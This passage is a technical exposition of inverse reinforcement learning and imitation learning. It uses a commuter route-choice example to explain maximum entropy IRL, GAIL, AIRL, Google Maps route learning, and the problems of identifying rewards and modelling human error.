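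The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the person beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list. It stops when no weights give the person more than a small margin. The result is a mixture of policies from the list, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each run.

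This guarantees performance, but not behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's. For the commuter, the algorithm might choose "always A" for 70% of runs and "always B" for the other 30%. If each run lasts a month, the average number of trips on each route is right, but no simulated month looks like hers, because each contains only one route.

### Choosing the least committed explanation

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also match feature totals, but they single out one distribution of behaviour among all those that fit. They take the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

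H = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ),

where ζ is a whole path from start to finish. Their argument is that any other choice would build in a preference that the data do not support.

Take a different commuter, with three routes of 24, 27 and 30 minutes and an average trip of 26 minutes. If minutes are the only feature, many habits match that average:

| Habit | 24 min | 27 min | 30 min | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
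| Never takes the slowest | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Never takes the middle one | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 0.64 |
| Maximum entropy | 51.4% | 30.5% | 18.1% | 1.01 |

The first two habits rule out a route for no reason that an average of 26 minutes could supply.

The formula for the third row comes from maximising H under two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the expected features Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) equal the observed average f̃. Attach a multiplier λ to the first constraint and a list of multipliers θ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

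−ln P(ζ) − 1 + λ + θ · f(ζ) = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. For the three-route commuter, θ is −0.174 per minute.

To find θ, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the recorded paths. The average log probability of the record is θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ). The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature total, so the gradient is

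∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. With θ = 0, the model gives each route a third of the trips and expects 27 minutes. The observed average is 26, so the gradient is −1 and the weight on minutes has to fall. A step of 0.1 times the gradient takes it to −0.1, where the model expects 26.41 minutes and the gradient has shrunk to −0.41. The search ends at −0.174, where the two totals agree.

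A city has too many paths to list, so the method works one junction at a time. A backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each junction, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from there to the destination. The probability of a turn is the share of that sum that comes from paths beginning with that turn. A forward pass then uses these probabilities, beginning at the starting point, to compute the expected number of times each road is used, which gives the expected feature totals.

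Counting all the continuations can change the probability of each path. Suppose one road leads straight to the destination, another forks into two, and all three paths are equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that chooses at each junction by the best path beyond it gives the direct path a half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this second result a flaw, because equally good plans get different probabilities. However, their own model still gives each forked path a third if the two differ only in which side of a small square they pass, though few drivers would think of them as separate routes.

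They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and each path had 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips, then used them to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

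| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Best path at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model improves modestly on the junction-by-junction model in the first two columns. The gain in the last column means that it gave a typical real route nearly three times as much probability. The 78.8% is a share of distance, but people sometimes misread it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), for example, reports it as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly.

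The 2008 version has a fault when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose the three-route commuter can choose between a road that always takes 27 minutes and one that takes 17 or 37 with equal probability. The original formula averages exp(reward) over the outcomes, which gives the faster trip more weight. It therefore predicts a 75% chance of choosing the risky road, even though the average times are equal. Rawat and Rust describe this as a bias towards risk. Ziebart and other colleagues removed it in 2010 by maximising *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices. The corrected method gives each road a 50% chance. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action may depend on the past but not on what happens later.

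### A toll on route A

Return to the 70/30 commuter. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(r_A − r_B), so

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

Now the city puts a toll on A that is worth 0.5 in the same units. The difference falls to 0.35, and the predicted share of A is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.35)) = 59%.

A clone trained only on data without tolls has no basis for predicting the effect of one. If its input leaves out the toll, it will keep predicting 70%. If its input includes the toll, the value was always zero in training, so training hasn't determined what the clone does when the toll is higher.

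This prediction assumes *noisy rationality*, which means that people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Under this assumption, we can infer the reward difference from how often the commuter chooses A, then use the new difference after the toll to predict how often she will choose it. The prediction also assumes that the toll only lowers the reward of A and doesn't change her preferences or the amount of noise in her choices. This assumption would fail if she took the toll as a sign that A will be less crowded, as she might.

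The size of the toll must also be estimated from other data, because the record contains no choice in which she gave up money and so cannot show how many dollars are worth 0.5. That data could come from drivers who already pay tolls, or from a survey that asks how many extra minutes she would drive to avoid paying. For the three-route commuter, 0.5 is worth just under three minutes.

The forecast can be badly wrong if the reward uses the wrong features. The commuter chooses route A 70% of the time, although it takes 30 minutes and route B takes 27. If minutes are the only feature, the method can match her behaviour only by assigning a reward of +0.28 to each minute, as if she enjoyed driving. It then predicts that a jam adding ten minutes to A would raise A's share to 98%. With a second feature for whatever she likes about A, the weight on minutes can be negative, but its size cannot be determined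 from a record in which the travel times never change.

### The same model in economics

Economists had been estimating almost the same model since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust, the second of whom helped to found that field, set the two side by side. In the economists' version the person does not choose at random. Each morning the commuter gets a private bonus from each route, which she can see and the researcher can't: an errand on the way, perhaps, or a wish for the view. She then takes the route with the higher total of reward and bonus. If the bonuses follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and are independent of each other, the probability of each action is

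π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where σ sets the size of the bonuses, and Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the expected value of what follows. This is the rule that causal entropy gives. With σ = 1, the commuter's bonuses favour B by more than 0.85 on 30% of days, and by more than 0.35 on 41%, so the toll again leaves A with 59%.

The estimation methods are similar too. Rust's *nested fixed-point* method has an outer loop that adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices more probable, and an inner loop that works out the best plan for each candidate reward. Because the inner loop is slow, Hotz and Miller proposed in 1993 to first estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data, then find the reward that would produce them. In machine learning terms, this is behavioural cloning followed by inferring a reward from the cloned policy.

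Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the randomness in people's choices as part of the policy, while economists attribute it to information that the researcher lacks. Zhu and Levinson's drivers, who might have been dropping off a child, fit the economists' reading. The distinction also affects forecasts. In the earlier example, the commuter chooses A on 10% of wet days and 90% of dry ones. A model that includes the weather infers a large reward difference on both kinds of day, so it predicts a much smaller response to the same toll than a model that leaves the weather out.

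| Forecaster | A before the toll | A after it |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without tolls in its input | 70% | 70% |
| Optimal choice, with A and B tied | any share | 0% |
| Noisy rationality | 70% | 59% |
| Noisy rationality, weather included | 70% | 65% |

Economists infer rewards mainly to make forecasts of this kind. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show what a lower one would do. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from data under the existing tax, then simulated the effects of other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most Danes better off, increase revenue and cut emissions.

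Nobody has tested that forecast with an experiment, but a few studies have been able to test theirs. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment with school subsidies in Mexico. According to Rawat and Rust, it accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This is the strongest kind of evidence for the approach, because the data used to estimate the model included no one who had received the subsidy.

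Such forecasts usually rest on *rational expectations*, the assumption that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. In the London Underground strike that Larcom and colleagues studied, a model with this assumption would have attributed commuters' avoidance of unfamiliar routes to dislike instead of ignorance. It would therefore have wrongly predicted that everyone would return to their usual routes after the strike.

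### Using a discriminator as the reward

Ziebart's method needs a list of situations and the probabilities of moving between them. A road map supplies both, but most human activities have no equivalent. Adversarial methods need only an environment where the learner can act. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's loop already contains the adversarial idea. In each round, the weights act as a classifier that separates the person's behaviour from that of every policy tried so far, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy whose behaviour the classifier labels as the person's.

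Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the weighted features with a neural network. Their method, GAIL, alternates between training two networks, the policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator takes a situation and an action and outputs the probability D that the pair came from the human record.

First, the program runs the policy and records what it does. The discriminator then trains on a mixture of human and generated pairs, learning to output values near 1 for the human pairs and near 0 for the generated ones. Next, the program gives each of the policy's actions a reward that rises with D, such as −ln(1 − D), and updates the policy with a policy-gradient method. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that the policy's objective includes a causal entropy term, which keeps its choices varied. The program then repeats these steps with the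 updated policy.

The best possible discriminator outputs the person's frequency divided by the sum of the person's and the policy's. For the 70/30 commuter this gives:

| Policy (A/B) | D for A | D for B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 70/30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90/10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.39 |

A policy earns more from A than from B when it takes A less often than she does, and more from B when it takes A more often. Leaving aside the entropy term, the two rewards are equal only when the policy matches her split. The discriminator avoids the collapse that a fixed reward caused because its scores change as the policy changes. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the end point, where the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from hers.

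GAIL compares how often the person and the policy reach each situation, as well as what they do there. If a driving policy drifts towards the kerb, the discriminator gets images that hardly occur in the human record, its output falls, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to avoid those situations. This addresses the accumulation of errors in plain cloning. But, like ALVINN, the policy learns to get back to the middle of the road without learning how this particular driver would do it. The policy also has to practise, which for driving means using a simulator. Training two networks against each other can also be unstable.

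Ho and Ermon describe their method as extracting a policy directly from data, as if inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning had produced it. The discriminator is a poor guide to what the person wants, because at the end point it scores A and B equally. Anyone who treated these scores as the commuter's reward would conclude that she doesn't care which route she takes. With a toll of 0.5 on A, noisy rationality would then predict that she takes A 38% of the time instead of 59%.

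### A reward that can be reused

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, or AIRL, changes the discriminator so that a reward is left over at the end. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced it in 2018, and Rawat and Rust set out the mathematics. The discriminator has to take the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability for the action and f is a learned function. When D reaches 0.5, exp(f) must equal π(a | s). For the commuter, f is then ln 0.7 for A and ln 0.3 for B. The difference is 0.85, just as in the maximum-entropy calculation, and the forecast with the toll is again 59%.

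For behaviour with several steps, f mixes the reward for a step with the value of where the step leads. A driver may take a slow and unpleasant ramp because it leads to a fast highway. AIRL therefore splits f into parts:

f = g(s, a) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation and β is a discount factor. The function h stands for how well placed the driver is in each situation, and g for the reward of the step itself. Ideally g holds her dislike of the ramp and h holds the advantage of being on the highway. If the highway closes, g remains valid, and reinforcement learning can use it to work out a new plan.

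Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if each action always has the same outcome in a given situation and both the reward and g depend only on the situation. They also tested AIRL on a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, the policy from GAIL failed completely, whereas an agent using AIRL's reward learned a new way to crawl. The test shows how a reusable reward can help, but an engineer wrote the ant's reward, which makes it easier to infer than a person's.

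Human choices rarely meet the conditions, since what people gain or lose usually depends on what they do. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) addressed this problem for readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They assumed that a reader who stops has a reward of zero from then on, which let them separate the pleasure of the next episode from the prospect of later ones. Their reward function takes the text of the chapters as input and allows for differences between readers.

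They then used it to compare ways of charging. Free access helped readers who were willing to pay a lot get through weaker episodes, and could increase their later purchases. Putting the paywalls at the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free raised revenue. Rawat and Rust report that this model, too, accurately predicted the behaviour of a treatment group after training on a control group.

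### Google Maps

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is to route-finding. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) used a road network with 200 million states and 110 million training routes, which users had driven over two weeks with navigation switched on. Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, with the work split across many.

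The researchers learned a reward instead of a policy because a reward takes fewer numbers to store. A policy needs separate probabilities for every destination, so its size grows with the square of the number of situations, whereas a reward needs only one number per turn, whatever the destination. Google can compute and store those numbers in advance, then use an ordinary route-finding program to find the best path when a user asks for directions.

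| Routes that matched the driver's exactly | Fastest route | Hand-tuned penalties | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Driving, nine test cities | 40.3% | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| Two-wheelers, nine test cities | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

The paper's main reported improvement, 16–24%, is relative to the hand-tuned system. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters, for which Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data. Exact matching is a strict test. On the looser measure of overlap with the real routes, the worldwide routes scored 72%, up from 69%.

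Most of the gain came from the size of the reward function. In the test cities, the maximum-entropy method gave these results for driving:

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted road features | 3,900 | 45.2% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 45.4% | 3.73 |
| One number per road segment | 360 million | 49.2% | 26.75 |
| Network plus one number per segment | 360 million | 50.1% | 2.89 |

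Giving each segment its own number added about four points, while the best algorithm beat the next best by a fraction of a point. The model in the third row predicts the right route far more often than the one in the first, but assigns much lower probability to the real routes. This hardly matters for recommendations, because Google needs only the best route, but a traffic simulation would need the probabilities.

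A separate reward for each road segment is also harder to apply elsewhere than a driver's dislike of minutes and left turns, and it can't be used for a road that hasn't been built. Some of these rewards don't describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for driving through it. When Barnes and colleagues applied rewards learned in one region to another, accuracy dropped, which they attribute to local preferences.

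The trips were recorded with navigation on, so some drivers were presumably following Google's suggestions rather than choosing routes freely. Barnes and colleagues also removed unusually long trips and trips with loops. That makes sense for recommending routes, but it discards some of the detours that a model of drivers should reproduce.

Their algorithm weighs all possible paths for a set number of steps, then assumes the single best path from there. Using ten steps gave slightly more accurate routes than weighing all paths to the end, the best result of any setting, and made training 70% faster. They suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, considering nearby options in detail and approximating the rest. The difference in accuracy was small, so this is only weak evidence about how people plan.

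Rawat and Rust still described the study as the largest of its kind in August 2026. They cite Zhao and Liang (2023), who applied AIRL to taxi trips in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust attribute the success of that work to road networks, where the outcome of each turn is certain, and to the modest aim of matching recorded trips rather than forecasting the effects of a change. Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple choice model to reproduce the probabilities of an AIRL policy, which gave them weights that a transport planner can interpret. Zhuang and colleagues (2024), however, found that rewards inferred from human drivers could guide a driving policy through scenarios it had not been trained on.

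## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

An inferred reward helps predict how someone will respond to a change only if it resembles the reward that drives her behaviour. Her behaviour alone can't confirm this, because different rewards can lead to the same choices even when we know exactly how she turns rewards into choices. Usually we don't know how she chooses either. For example, a commuter who keeps taking the slower road may like it, or she may be bad at picking the faster one.

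### Different rewards, same choices

Suppose a driver always takes the best route. Doubling the reward of every route leaves the same one on top, and so does adding the same constant to each. *Potential shaping* is a less obvious change with the same property. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

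where γ is the discount factor. A path gains the potential of each situation on arrival and loses it again on departure, so the potentials along the way cancel. If the destination has a potential of zero, the total for every path from the same starting point changes by −Φ(start), and no path gains on another.

Shaping leaves noisy choices unchanged too. Take a driver who can get to work by a ramp and then a highway, or by a local road, and who uses the highway on 70% of days. With noisy rationality and no discounting, both of these sets of rewards fit her:

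| | Ramp | Highway | Local road | Highway trips now | With a toll of 0.5 on the ramp | With a slip road replacing the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hates the ramp | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.85 | 70% | 59% | 91% |
| She doesn't mind the ramp | 0 | −2 | −2.85 | 70% | 59% | 70% |

Giving the start of the highway a potential of 1.5 turns the rewards of someone who hates the ramp into those of someone who doesn't mind it. The toll forecast is the same for both because a toll subtracts the same known amount from either set of rewards. The slip-road forecasts differ because the slip road, which has a reward of 0, replaces something whose reward can't be determined from the record. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who show that this ambiguity doesn't affect some important classes of forecasts, although it does affect others.

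Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains under noisy rationality. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) as the value of being in each situation. Exactly one reward then produces both:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ sets the amount of randomness and P gives the probability of each next situation. A network of 1,000 junctions with three exits each has 3,000 rewards. The driver's choices supply only 2,000 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, one for each junction. More trips don't help, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of her policy.

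Setting every v(s) to zero gives r = λ ln π. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward, and can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a person's behaviour gives no information about rewards in situations they never reach.

Someone who always chooses perfectly reveals even less, because her choices show which action is best but not by how much. Noisy choices also show the size of the difference if the amount of noise is known. For example, doubling the rewards of the commuter who chooses A 70% of the time would raise that share to 84%, which is inconsistent with her record.

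### When the way of choosing is unknown

In practice, nobody tells the observer how noisy the commuter is. Let β be her sensitivity to reward, so that her probability of taking A is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

The earlier calculation of the toll's effect assumed β = 1. Other values fit the same record:

| How she chooses | β | r_A − r_B | A before the toll | A after a toll of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
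| Ordinary noise | 1 | 0.85 | 70% | 59% |
| Half as sensitive to reward | 0.5 | 1.69 | 70% | 65% |
| Systematically prefers the worse option | −1 | −0.85 | 70% | 79% |

A commuter with a β of −1 takes route A because it is worse, and takes it more often when the toll makes it worse still. Nobody chooses routes this way all the time, but people do repeat some choices they would rather not make, and in a record of their behaviour those choices look the same as the ones they prefer.

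Introducing the toll would show which of the three explanations is right only if the city already knew that paying is bad for the commuter, and how bad. The three forecasts differ only because they all assume that the toll lowers her reward for A by exactly 0.5. If the toll instead lowers the less sensitive commuter's reward for A by 1, her use of A falls to 59% of trips. If the perverse commuter enjoys paying, so that the toll raises her reward for A by 0.5, her use of A also falls to 59%.

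*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a general argument from this problem. It describes a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all her biases and limitations. The paper supposes that an observer knows her policy and environment perfectly, so further observation can't help.

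Armstrong and Mindermann first show that any reward fits a person's policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs what she does. They then use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a machine does to try to help her, some compatible reward makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many curves fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as any can be:

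| Planner | Reward | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs her policy | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

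These explanations are short because each consists of her policy plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, since running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the policy.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even establish whether the commuter wants something or its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the correct reward and have the correct planner reverse it back before using it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. One explanation of this kind is that she enjoys tolls but acts against her own preferences.

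In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that an explanation people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones. Such an explanation has to include how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to reproduce the exact size of each effect. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and individuals, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The policy alone therefore doesn't seem to determine these details.

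This step is the weakest part of the argument. If behaviour does come from a reward and an imperfect planner, describing them may be the shortest way to describe the policy. The correct explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones. A preference for simplicity would still not identify the correct one, and the problem of the reversed sign would remain. The argument also depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could give any explanation a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages, although nobody has precisely defined a reasonable one.

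"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People already seem to share some of these, since they often agree when they judge one another's wishes and errors.

### What narrows the possibilities

If we know how someone chooses, watching her in a second environment can settle much of the ambiguity about her reward. If the slip road let the driver avoid the ramp and the share of her trips on the highway rose to 91%, that would show she had hated the ramp. For people who choose optimally, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a few environments are enough if the experimenter can design them freely.

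Under noisy rationality, Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. Their formula has to give the same reward in both environments, so for every action in every situation

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = λ ln[π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)].

The right-hand side comes from the observed behaviour, and the unknowns are the values v₁ and v₂, two for each situation. With n situations, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if these equations leave exactly one number free, meaning their coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for this setting. The road network has 3,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns. If the two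 environments are the same, many of the equations repeat each other and 1,000 numbers stay free.

The second environment can involve a different person only if both people have the same reward and choose in the way the formula assumes. Adding more environments doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, because these can include the person's policy for every environment.

Another option is to fix the reward of one action in each situation in advance. Rawat and Rust explain that this supplies the missing numbers, one per situation. The study of serial fiction did this by fixing the reward for readers who stopped. However, a wrong assumption doesn't make the fit worse. For example, anyone who assumes that the driver doesn't mind the ramp will match her trips perfectly but may still be wrong about the slip road.

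Researchers sometimes have good outside evidence about what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues examined where professional tennis players choose to serve. It is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, which is a clearer goal than most everyday activities have. The researchers could therefore treat the reward as known and use the choices to infer what the players believed about their chances.

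It also helps to know something about how a person's choices develop. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before finding out that she likes thrillers most. If we assume only that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero as she learns, her behaviour can reveal her best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. If we also assume that her choices settle into noisy rationality with a known sensitivity, we can recover the sizes of the rewards, provided their total is fixed in advance.

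### When the assumed way of choosing is wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in that assumption still allow a correct result. A method that assumes perfect choices can't guarantee one if the person departs from that assumption at all. But a method that assumes noisy rationality still finds a reward with the correct best policy if the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes, even if her mistakes don't follow the pattern the method assumes.

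The method also ranks all policies correctly when its only error is a wrong but still positive value for the sensitivity. This is why the commuter with half the usual sensitivity still prefers A, although the toll forecast changes from 59% to 65%.

These guarantees no longer hold if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a small error of this kind can do great harm, contrary to what they had presumed two years earlier. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart, and an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a reward about that far from the true one.

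Potential shaping can change rewards without changing behaviour. Suppose a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. If the reward for going to the stop rises by 90 and the reward for the next leg falls by 100, the two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.90, and her behaviour stays the same. At a discount factor of 0.89, stopping gains a value of 1, which is more than the 0.85 difference in value between the commuter's two routes. However small the error in the discount factor, large enough changes of this kind can reverse the choice.

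Errors about the environment have a similar effect. In another of their examples, an agent walks on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, and another −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so an observer can't tell them apart from the agent's behaviour there. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

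Small errors in the observed behaviour could also reverse the conclusion. Under noisy rationality, a commuter who takes A on 50.1% of days prefers A, and one who takes it on 49.9% prefers B. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring a minimum size for all rewards does not solve this, because a reward can be large and still have little effect on choices.

These are worst cases. It would be strange for a traveller to gain 90 on reaching a stop and lose 100 on leaving it, and a method that excludes such rewards may avoid the problem, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. But it is difficult to exclude them without also excluding the true reward. Economists often restrict the reward to a known formula with a few adjustable numbers. The accurate forecast of the Mexican school subsidies suggests that inferred preferences can be useful even without a guarantee that covers every possible reward.

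People may also discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. Experiments suggest that they give a reward t steps away a weight closer to 1/(1 + kt), known as *hyperbolic discounting*, than to the usual γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

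−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

beforehand, so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. One person might stick to the original plan, another might buy the membership and never use it, and a third might foresee this and not buy it.

Skalse and Abate analysed noisy versions of all three. They found that even with unlimited data and the correct model of the person, her reward remains too ambiguous to predict what she would do if she discounted differently. This holds in nearly all environments whenever the two kinds of discounting give the next step a different weight relative to the present. An assistant meant to help her keep to her plans would therefore struggle, because her behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to find the best plan for someone who weighs the future consistently.

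### When the ambiguity matters

Even when many rewards fit the same behaviour, a model can reproduce that behaviour in familiar conditions. A behavioural clone uses no reward, and a method that infers a reward can use any that leads to the right policy, even one as odd as Google's reward for the Nottingham gate.

Predicting behaviour under new conditions is harder, because explanations that fit past behaviour equally well may predict different responses to the change. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that even with a correct model of how someone chooses, the reward inferred from their behaviour may not give the right optimal policy once the transition probabilities change. A forecaster still doesn't have to settle every question about what the person wants. The ordinary commuter who dislikes tolls and the perverse one who enjoys them respond identically to any toll, so either explanation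 gives the right forecast.

Acting on the commuter's behalf does require choosing between the two explanations. A navigation app should send her along A if she chooses in the ordinary way, and along B if she systematically picks what is worse for her. Predicting her choices correctly can't show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same predictions. The app could ask her which route she prefers, but that assumes her answers reflect what she wants better than her driving does.

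## Modelling human error, short planning and learning

Inferring someone's reward from their choices requires an assumption about how the reward leads to those choices. The usual assumption, noisy rationality, is that mistakes are random. But people often repeat the same mistakes, or go wrong because they look only a second or two ahead. Someone new to a city may also still be learning which roads suit them. Models that account for these patterns can predict people better, but each needs further assumptions or more data.

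### Mistakes that repeat

Noisy rationality gives a whole sequence τ of situations and actions the probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(β Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)),

where β is the person's sensitivity to reward and γ is the discount factor. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she takes the best action. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out a consequence of this formula. If the forecaster knows the reward and the current situation, the person's earlier actions make no difference to the forecast.

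Suppose a woman walks to work by route A or route B, and a forecaster knows that B is better for her by 0.85. With β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of 30%. She then takes A four days in a row, which would happen less than 1% of the time if she chose afresh each morning. The formula still gives A a probability of 30% on the fifth day.

The forecaster could instead revise the reward and conclude that she prefers A. That would fit her walks, but the forecaster could be mistaking habit or ignorance for a preference, as in the London Underground strike example.

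Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of sequences:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Better policies are more probable, but each person has one policy and sticks to it, so every observed action is evidence about which policy is hers.

Suppose there are only two possible policies, one that takes A on 90% of days and one that takes it on 10%. Counting a single day's reward, the second is better by 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, which makes it about twice as probable at the start. But taking A on a given day is nine times as likely under the first policy, so a single observation of A reverses the forecast.

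| Forecast for A | Before any observation | After one day on A | After four days on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Distribution over policies | 37% | 76% | 90% |

Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers as input. Each list produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and for variety among them. They then draw 50,000 policies, let each play one game, and train a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This method requires knowing the reward but uses no human data.

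They tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, using recordings of people playing in three kitchens. Noisy rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The distribution over policies did nearly as well as a clone trained on other people's games, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

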